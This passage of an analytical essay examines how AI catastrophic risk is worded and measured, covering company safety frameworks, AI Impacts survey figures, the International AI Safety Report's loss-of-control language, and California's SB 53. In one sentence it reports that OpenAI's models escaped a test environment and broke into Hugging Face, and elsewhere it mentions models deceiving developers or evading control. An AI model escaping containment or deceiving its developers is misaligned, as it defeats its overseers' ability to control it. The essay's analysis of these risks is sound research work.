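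A better answer to both objections is that "cannot rule out" is informative if the company decides in advance what would count as ruling something out. For example, 300 failures on a set list of tasks might be enough, while a single success would mean stricter safeguards. The phrase then describes a test result, and the company cannot use it whenever it is convenient. Anthropic came fairly close to this in May 2025. It used the phrase for Opus 4 but not for Sonnet 4, and it ruled out that Opus 4 needed the even stricter safeguards of the next level.

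OpenAI's case is weaker on this point. Its framework provides for test scores, set in advance, that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. But the final decision also depends on a judgement of all the evidence, and the company published no scores on 7 August. When it announced its conclusion in September, it reported that Astra had scored 100 percent on an existing test. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI had then built a new test from more recently disclosed flaws. This was sensible, but it means OpenAI did not fix all of its evidence in advance.

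Fixing the test would not be enough if the company can change the requirements that a result triggers. Days before Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies could not be trusted to police themselves.

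Anthropic had also committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others without strong safeguards continued. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but that does not oblige it to pause when it cannot rule something out. In August, after OpenAI described its own pause, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

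## Expert surveys and the 5 percent figure

Anthropic and OpenAI described their risks in words and gave no probability of catastrophe. News reports often cite a figure of 5 percent, which comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. The group surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The latest round with full published results is from 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. The 2022 round had 738 respondents from two of those venues.

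### Four questions about nearly the same disaster

Almost all respondents answered a question in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Near the end of the survey, each person also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. All three asked "What probability do you put on" a named cause leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose power over their own future.

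| What the question named | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", as one of five outcomes | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| "future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
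| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", with the limit "within the next 100 years" | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

### Why the narrower disaster cannot be more probable

In both years, the median was 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10 percent when the cause was a failure to control AI. Loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause such a disaster. Another would be somebody using AI to design a virus. So:

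probability from AI = probability through loss of control + probability in every other way

The last term cannot be negative. Someone who gives 6 percent to loss of control and 2 percent to everything else has to give 8 percent to AI in general. Anyone who gave 10 percent to loss of control and 5 percent to AI in general would contradict themselves.

Nobody in the survey gave inconsistent answers to the two questions, because each person saw only one. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Grace and her colleagues offer two explanations for the higher estimates on the control question. By chance, the people who got that question may have been more worried to begin with. The other explanation is the *representativeness heuristic*, which is judging how probable something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. A story in which people lose control of their machines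 may be easier to picture than unspecified "advances", and so seem more probable.

Chance could reasonably explain the gap in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each question, but this became less plausible in 2023, when the same gap appeared in much larger groups. Judging by the published standard deviations, the 2023 means of 16.2 and 19.4 percent are about 2.7 standard errors apart, a difference that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. Some respondents may also have answered an easier question, how likely people are to fail to control AI, without allowing for the chance that humanity gets through the failure.

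The medians make this effect look bigger than it was. People like round numbers, so their answers cluster at 5 and 10 percent. For AI in general, 47 percent of respondents gave an answer of 10 percent or more, so the median was 5 percent. For loss of control, 51 percent did, so the median was 10 percent. A difference of four percentage points in the share of respondents answering 10 percent or more therefore doubled the median, the number that a headline would quote.

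Wording changed the researchers' forecasts of timing much more. Those who named the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task gave a combined answer of 17 years away. Others gave the probability for set years, and their combined answers put the 50 percent point 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined date was 2116 instead of 2047.

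### Blanks, bins and odds

The format of the answer can matter as much as the question. In 2023, researchers gave an "extremely bad" outcome an average probability of 9 percent when it was one of five outcomes. Largely the same researchers gave extinction or disempowerment an average of between 14 and 19 percent when they had a single blank to fill in.

The five-outcome question should have drawn higher answers than the single-blank question, because it assumed that the powerful machines would exist and its "extremely bad" outcome sounds like the broader category. The two results are consistent only if respondents saw a lot of danger from weaker AI. It is more likely that the question format influenced the answers. Someone with no idea of the answer puts 20 percent on the worst outcome if they split 100 percent evenly among five, but may well write 50 percent in a single blank.

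Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from a related study, in which two groups of college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of almost a million. At that ratio, if one group had said 5 percent, the other would have said roughly 1 in 20 million. The group with the lower estimates had first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Because the examples and the answer format changed together, the study cannot separate their effects.

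In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Grace argues that an AI researcher's "5 percent" probably does not mean something far smaller. She reasons that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not, even though the first group had probably come across more examples of rare events.

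The argument about whole numbers works well against rounding. It is weaker against the possibility that a scale from 0 to 100 suggests what a normal answer looks like, because someone influenced that way would really come to believe 5 percent. The comparison with people who had thought more about the subject is also hard to interpret, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

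A multiple-choice question could push answers down in a similar way. If it offered fourteen options below 10 percent, starting at 0.0001 percent, and only two above 90, respondents might take the many small options as a hint that small answers are normal, much as listeners take a hint from a speaker's choice of phrase. AI Impacts avoided this by having respondents fill in a blank, so its survey can't show how large the effect would be among AI researchers.

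Scales can also have too few low options. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put a version of the general AI Impacts question to people who had come to hear Soares argue at Harvard that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They offered seven ranges, starting with "Under 5%" and "5–20%", and counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. An estimate of 5 percent therefore counted as 12.5 percent, and an estimate of 0.001 percent as 2.5 percent.

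The median was 50 percent before the event and 70 percent after it. The scale can explain only a little of the gap between these figures and the researchers' 5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and they answered on the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Kestin and Soares list both facts among their reasons for caution.

### The objection that the question promotes the threat

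When the 2023 results came out, several researchers criticised the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that merely asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. He declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected in particular to having to assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which some researchers do not accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

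Grace told the magazine that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In the FAQ she adds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", which means few people could have signed up because they were worried. Among respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the social effects of such machines, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent.

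This is a good reply to the suspicion that worried researchers flooded the survey, but Dietterich's point was about how the question affects the people who answer it. The survey's results partly support him. The average was lower when "extremely bad" appeared beside four other outcomes, two of them good, than when extinction appeared alone. The median was the same, however, so the format mostly affected people who gave high figures. Naming extinction also did not force respondents to take it seriously, since in 2022 a quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0 percent.

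Dietterich's complaint about the assumption applies only to the five-outcome question, because the three direct questions do not make it. Van Erven's complaint is fair, but respondents gave higher estimates on the one question that named a mechanism, loss of control, than on the vague one, so more detail might have made the survey more alarming.

The magazine's headline states that the survey exaggerates the risk. The article gives reasons to doubt the survey's 5 percent figure, but it contains no other estimate of the risk, so it does not show that the true figure is lower.

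### Half of researchers say 5 percent or more

A *median* is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. If the median is 5 percent, at least half of the respondents said 5 percent or more and at least half said 5 percent or less, but a headline has room for only one of these statements.

Suppose that ten researchers give these probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe, in percent:

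0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30, 90

The fifth and sixth answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The answers add up to 160, so the mean is 16 percent, which is close to the actual mean for the general question in 2023.

| Possible headline | Figure behind it |
|---|---|
| Most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe | 7 of 10 |
| Most AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or less | 6 of 10 |
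| AI researchers see a 16% chance of catastrophe on average | Mean |
| Four in ten AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe | 4 of 10 |
| Only one in five AI researchers sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe | 2 of 10 |

"More than 10 percent" and "10 percent or higher" differ only in whether they include people who answered exactly 10. Grace and colleagues write that up to 51.4 percent of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but the matching chart refers to 10 percent or higher. The chart must be right, because if more than half had answered above 10 percent on the control question, its median would also have been above 10.

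The mean is the better figure for deciding on precaution, provided one trusts every researcher equally. In an expected-loss calculation, a 16 percent risk justifies more than three times as much spending as a 5 percent risk. But the mean depends heavily on a few people. If the researcher who said 90 percent were excluded, the mean of the remaining nine answers would be 7.8 percent, while the median would still be 5 percent.

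Writers have cited different numbers from the 2023 survey. Scientific American reported that half of respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the 38 percent who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* wrongly calls the 5 percent figure a mean.

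Some of these versions also leave out part of the outcome being estimated. The 14.4 percent and 5 percent figures both cover disempowerment as well as extinction, but newspapers reported the 5 percent as the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Grace accepts that this simplification can mislead. She thinks literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind, since some of them wrote in other disasters.

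A forecast stated as a percentage still has a direction. In the climate experiments, a percentage drew attention to the event about as strongly as "a small probability" did. If that carries over to AI forecasts, "a 5 percent chance of extinction" will make readers think of extinction, even when a journalist chose the number to sound neutral.

### Newer panels and other catastrophes

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace wrote the FAQ in October 2025. More recent figures come from other groups and mostly measure different events.

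The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe it as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. In the wave of May and June 2026, the experts estimated the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for two scenarios:

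| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimate "by 2100" here is 2 or 10 percent, depending on the scenario, and a headline that omits the scenario could use either figure. To combine them into a single figure, one needs to know how probable each scenario is.

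The panel's first report did not help with this, because it wrongly stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would describe progress as rapid when asked in 2030. Suppose that an expert sees a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and expects 90 percent of the panel to call it rapid if it happens and 20 percent to call it rapid if it doesn't. That expert should answer 36 percent (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20). The institute corrected the report, but some of the experts had probably misread the question too, and at least one said that he had.

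The meaning of "catastrophe" varies between studies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panelists answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took extra measures.

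In that study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a collapse of democratic norms or privacy. US policymakers value a life at $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 lives, one hundredth of the million-death threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute also used $100 billion in damage as a threshold for what it calls a smaller-scale harm event, but it included any event that kills 50 people as well. Its median expert gave such an event a 62 percent chance by 2050.

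The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very worried experts can raise. Each expert spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so a completely uncertain expert would again have put 20 percent on the worst level. The MIT team argues that under most established risk frameworks, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and require measures against it. The strength of that argument depends on which of the catastrophes the experts had in mind.

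Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, in a question that did not mention disempowerment. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of their paper that the median answer was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The narrower wording cannot explain that gap, because both groups answered the same question. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either group's views.

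A researcher can also give extinction a 5 percent chance without considering it their main worry. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what concerned them, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most did not say the existential threat. That is compatible with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list.

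The AI Impacts surveys also asked directly about a form of precaution, giving more priority to AI safety research. The share of respondents who wanted society to do this rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent. Respondents were divided on the more demanding step of slowing AI progress. Asked about the next five years, 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster progress would.

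## The International AI Safety Report and other official wording

When AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that failing to control AI would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, about half answered 10 percent or more. The International AI Safety Report, which governments launched at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, describes expert opinion on a closely related danger without using numbers.

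That danger is *loss of control*, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, though it could also do much less damage. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

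### From three groups of experts to two

The writers have described the disagreement among experts differently each time.

| Version | How likely experts consider loss of control |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Likelihood of extreme failures "remains highly contentious" |
| January 2025 | "Implausible" to some, "likely to occur" to others, and to a third group "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention" |
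| February 2026 | "Implausible" to some, and to others "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" |

The first row comes from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and the second from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps the earlier statement that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly" but changes the description of the experts that follows it.

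The 2026 wording omits the group that considers loss of control likely, so readers can no longer tell that some experts expect it to happen. An expert who puts the probability at 70 percent and one who puts it at 1 percent could now both belong to the group that thinks the risk merits attention. The 2025 executive summary also referred to "the next several years", while the 2026 wording gives no time limit. The writers may only have wanted a shorter sentence.

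Neither edition gives the size of the groups, which matters a great deal for precaution. Suppose the three groups in the 2025 edition estimated the risk at 0.1, 5 and 60 percent. If the groups are equally large, the average is about 22 percent. If half of the experts are in the first group, 45 percent in the second and 5 percent in the third, the average is about 5 percent. "Varies greatly" fits both cases, although the expected loss is about four times as high in the first.

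"Implausible" presumably directs attention to people staying in control, and "likely to occur" to their losing it. "Warrants attention" is advice, not a probability. People in the stock-tip experiments had to infer the advice from the forecast, but here the writers attribute it directly to the experts. The advice is based on the severity of the outcome, which Bengio and his co-authors also stress in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

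### Why there is no percentage

Neither full edition of the International AI Safety Report includes a probability in its section on loss of control. Disagreement about the risk makes a figure hard to choose, and the writers give several reasons for that disagreement. In 2024, they noted that little research had assessed the risk, and that expert opinion could offer guidance but "cannot replace research". In 2025, they called the probability "particularly contested", probably in part because the evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate.

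Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three things that would all have to be present. AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. Moderate disagreements about each step multiply into a large one about the outcome:

probability = capability × tendency, given the capability × opportunity, given both

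An expert who gives these steps 80, 50 and 50 percent arrives at 20 percent, while one who gives them 40, 20 and 25 percent arrives at 2 percent. Their estimates differ by a factor of 2 or 2.5 at each step and by a factor of 10 at the end.

As with Anthropic's labels, these reasons count against publishing a single number but not against publishing a range, which here could be the spread of experts' answers. The 2026 edition already includes forecasts of AI capabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute. But readers might mistake any survey figure in an official report for the panel's own finding, and the AI Impacts surveys show how much the answer depends on the question. Leaving out the number is defensible, but it leaves policymakers without a probability to multiply by the size of the loss.

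Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", meaning that nobody knows the probability. Someone skimming the sentence could take "uncertain" as doubt that the event will happen. Many people who read about Marianne's migraine treatment seem to have understood the word that way.

The 2025 edition includes one forecast about the capabilities needed for loss of control. It calls their arrival within several years "impossible to rule out" if AI progress is extremely rapid and "unlikely" if progress is slower. It gives no probability for extremely rapid progress, so readers can choose whichever half of the forecast supports their view.

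Both editions are reassuring about the present, since their writers agree that existing systems cannot cause a loss of control. The 2026 edition is based on evidence published before December 2025, more than half a year before OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

### What "can", "could" and "may" leave open

In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) found that people completed "can" statements with the most extreme outcome in the range. If laptop batteries last between two and four hours, a speaker will say that a battery "can" last four. People also thought these outcomes were probable, although extreme outcomes are usually rare.

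"Can" therefore describes the best or worst case without giving its probability, and someone who reads that AI "can" cause a catastrophe may assume a probability much higher than the writer had in mind. This is an inference from other topics, since the study was not about AI.

"Could" and "may" differ from "can" in ordinary English. "Could" often implies a condition, as in "this model could help build a weapon if someone removed its safeguards", while "may" implies that the speaker is unsure. All three words direct attention to the event happening, and a claim using any of them is true at any probability above zero. Readers in the Norwegian pre-test took "possible" to mean about 53 percent. If people understand "may" the same way, "AI may cause a catastrophe" conveys a higher probability than most surveyed AI researchers would give.

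The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows how much official prose relies on words instead of numbers to describe risk. In its executive summary, the panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability. Later it writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy. As with Anthropic's "higher than for previous models", readers learn that the risk is rising but not how high it was to begin with.

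The panel also writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. Taken literally, this would be true even if agents disobeyed only once in a billion tasks. The panel immediately adds that evidence of actual violations is accumulating, so here the phrase understates what is known. In the Reuters account carried by Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), the missing guarantee is about catastrophic harm. That is a much larger event, and "no guarantee" conveys almost nothing about its probability. The panel's first comprehensive report will follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

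### Intelligence agencies and their percentages

Some official bodies do tie their words to numbers. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets the standards for written analysis by US intelligence agencies, assigns numerical ranges to probability terms. Two sets of online research notes, *Seven-Point Probability Scale Confirmed* (2026) and *C009 — ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026), reproduce these ranges. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment maintains.

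| US phrase | US band | UK phrase | UK band |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | remote chance | 0–5% |
| very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| likely | 55–80% | likely or probable | 55–75% |
| very likely | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
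| almost certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95–100% |

The two lexicons can give the same probability opposite directions. An analyst who puts an event at 42 percent would call it "unlikely" in Washington and "a realistic possibility" in London. (The IPCC's authors would write "about as likely as not".)

Most of the phrases for low probabilities are negative. The AI researchers' median estimate of a 10 percent chance of disaster through loss of control would be "very unlikely" in the American lexicon and "highly unlikely" in the British one. An American analyst would describe a 4 percent chance of extinction as "almost no chance" or "remote", though few people would expect those phrases to mean a 1-in-25 chance of extinction.

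"Remote chance" is harder to classify. It has the same structure as "a small chance", which is positive, but "remote" may be strong enough to outweigh the noun, as "exceptionally small" seemed to do in the landslide study. Juanchich and colleagues did not test "remote chance" or "realistic possibility".

Neither scale was made for very improbable disasters. The American scale starts at 1 percent, so it has no phrase for 0.08 percent, the probability that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow. The British scale has a phrase for that figure, but the same phrase also covers 4 percent, which is 50 times as high.

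### A risk register with no score for AI

Governments also keep risk registers, which are lists of possible emergencies ranked by likelihood and impact. The United Kingdom's 2023 National Risk Register scores likelihood from 1 to 5:

| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

This scale suits catastrophic risks better than the yardstick because it has three levels within the range that British analysts call a "remote chance". The scores apply to a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, so officials name an extreme outcome, as people do when they say what "can" happen, and then say how likely it is.

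But the government listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that causes continuing problems instead of a single emergency, and it did not score chronic risks this way. The 2023 register therefore includes AI but, like a statement that an AI catastrophe "may" happen, gives no likelihood for one.

### "Foreseeable and material" risk in California

Lawmakers can avoid the problem by making duties depend on something easier to measure than probability. California did this in SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that it enacted in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

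- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition is exact about harm but vague about probability, because the law's list of definitions does not explain "foreseeable" or "material". A 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 60 people is an expected loss of 0.6 lives, while a 0.01 percent chance of a pandemic that kills a million is an expected loss of 100. It is unclear whether the pandemic would be too improbable to count as a "material" risk.

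For most of the law's duties this does not matter, because they apply regardless of how probable a catastrophe is.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| Those that also have annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it; publish summaries of their risk assessments; regularly send the state summaries about internal use |

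A company that considers a catastrophe practically impossible still has to do all this. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's own rules, by contrast, whether a precaution applied depended on words such as "unlikely" and "likely". SB 53 requires large developers to set out thresholds for capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the thresholds.

Two provisions do depend on how a risk compares with something else or how a company describes it. A developer must report a model that deceives it in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. To decide whether this applies, the developer must compare the risk before and after, but it does not need a percentage for either.

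The law also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It would be hard to prove that a label such as "very low" is false, because the company has not said which probabilities it covers. A published figure of 0.01 percent would be easier to challenge. The prohibition might therefore give companies a reason to prefer words to numbers, although nobody has shown that it has. Choosing "unlikely" over "a small chance" probably would not violate the prohibition, since both accurately describe the same estimate.

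*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. Officials would then have to choose whether to express that likelihood as a number or in words. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate.

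### Who reused the wording

The clearest reuse of the report's wording is by researchers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the 2025 sentence about the three groups and concludes that the field needs better methods for assessing the risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still has a section on the subject. More research is one natural response to disagreement, but the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report also warned that waiting until the risk becomes clear might not leave enough time to prepare.

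SB 53 may borrow wording from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The legislature's findings describe catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", and the 2025 edition uses the same two categories and three examples. The legislature may instead have taken them from the state's own expert group, whose recommendations it cites. It left out the disagreement among experts and wrote that "there is concern that" AI systems "could have" such capabilities.

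Ministers did not repeat the sentence about likelihood when they introduced the 2026 edition. In their forewords, Kanishka Narayan of the United Kingdom and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India wrote about cooperation, trust and access to AI. Narayan's statement in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* was also about trust and responsible development. Bengio and colleagues cite an earlier official text, the Bletchley Declaration that governments agreed at the 2023 summit, to explain their focus on the most advanced AI.

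None of this shows that the report's wording changed a policy or anyone's support for precaution. Nobody appears to have given officials two versions of the sentence and compared their decisions, and a law like SB 53 has too many other causes for readers to infer the effect of one phrase from its text.

Journalists and lawyers made small changes to the wording when they reported it. Computer Weekly quoted the 2025 sentence almost in full. In 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law blog Inside Privacy, changed "varies greatly" to "vary widely", which makes no difference. A change in Computer Weekly's article on the 2026 edition matters more. Bengio and colleagues had written that the evidence was insufficient to determine "whether and how" today's capabilities would develop into a risk of losing control. Computer Weekly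 reported that there was too little evidence to determine "when or how" AI systems would reach that point, which makes it sound as if they eventually will.

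## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Researchers have tested many messages about AI on the public, mostly in the United States. They varied the emotional tone of an article, the danger it described, the arguments in it or the background to a poll question. Some of these changes substantially affected concern and support for precaution, but none altered only the direction of a probability phrase. Nobody seems to have tested how officials react to two wordings of the same AI risk.

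### Fear and hope

A master's student at Oxford randomly split 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misuse them or because people lose control of them. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising work on reducing them, and the third discussed the dangers first and then the solutions. The fourth group was the control.

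Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Nine percent of those who read the fear article chose 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

The student also asked about two policies. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hope article, but the three articles' effects did not differ significantly. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development.

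The student wrote the articles, which differed in more than emotion, since the hope article described safety work that the fear article left out. The student also admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses, so the finer comparisons are tentative.

### Why concern and support for regulation can come apart

People who think a danger is serious may still doubt that a particular law would reduce it. The expected benefit of a precaution depends on both:

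expected benefit = probability of catastrophe × loss × share of the risk that the precaution removes

Suppose one person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent but thinks a new agency would remove only a twentieth of the risk. That person expects the agency to lower the probability by half a percentage point. Someone who puts the probability at 4 percent but thinks the agency would remove a quarter of the risk expects a reduction of one point, and so has twice as much reason to support the agency despite being less worried.

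The fear article mainly raised the perceived risk. Readers of the hope article thought regulation would work better and found the article more credible, which explains at least part of their support, according to the student's analysis. People who felt more fear were also more likely to support regulation, so fear did not backfire. But hopeful feelings lowered support for a pause, perhaps because people who believe others are solving the problem see less need to stop.

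Polling shows a similar pattern. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults for the research group Rethink Priorities. People who worried more about AI, or thought it more likely to cause extinction within 50 years, were more likely to support a pause. Neither worry nor perceived extinction risk was robustly linked to support for an FDA-style agency. Although 72 percent of respondents worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, 70 percent wanted such an agency.

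Changing people's beliefs may also change which laws they support without changing what they do themselves. In an experiment with 993 people, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* tested information suggesting that unrestricted AI tools erode students' quantitative skills. The information shifted beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations and increased support for collective restrictions, but had virtually no effect on demand for the tools. Parents may reasonably fear that a child who gives up AI alone will fall behind classmates who keep using it, and a rule for everyone would remove that worry.

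To learn whether a phrase affects support for precaution, researchers have to ask about the precaution itself, because a question about concern is a poor substitute.

### Which dangers move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

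Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. In the results section, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the worst theme in every demographic group.

The researchers conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method can only rank messages against each other. A message about extinction might rank below one about children and still make people more willing to act than no message would. The study could not test this because it had no control group that saw no messages. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single weak one can lower the average, as happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist did badly.

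*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI. They were much more concerned about present harms than about existential risks, and the catastrophic headlines did not draw their attention away from the present harms.

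*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those with identifiable victims raised more than those with statistics. Participants' ratings of how vivid each story was accounted for the difference. A probability of catastrophe is a statistic about an event that has no victims yet, so any wording of it may raise less concern than a story about identifiable victims.

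### Articles about benefits and risks

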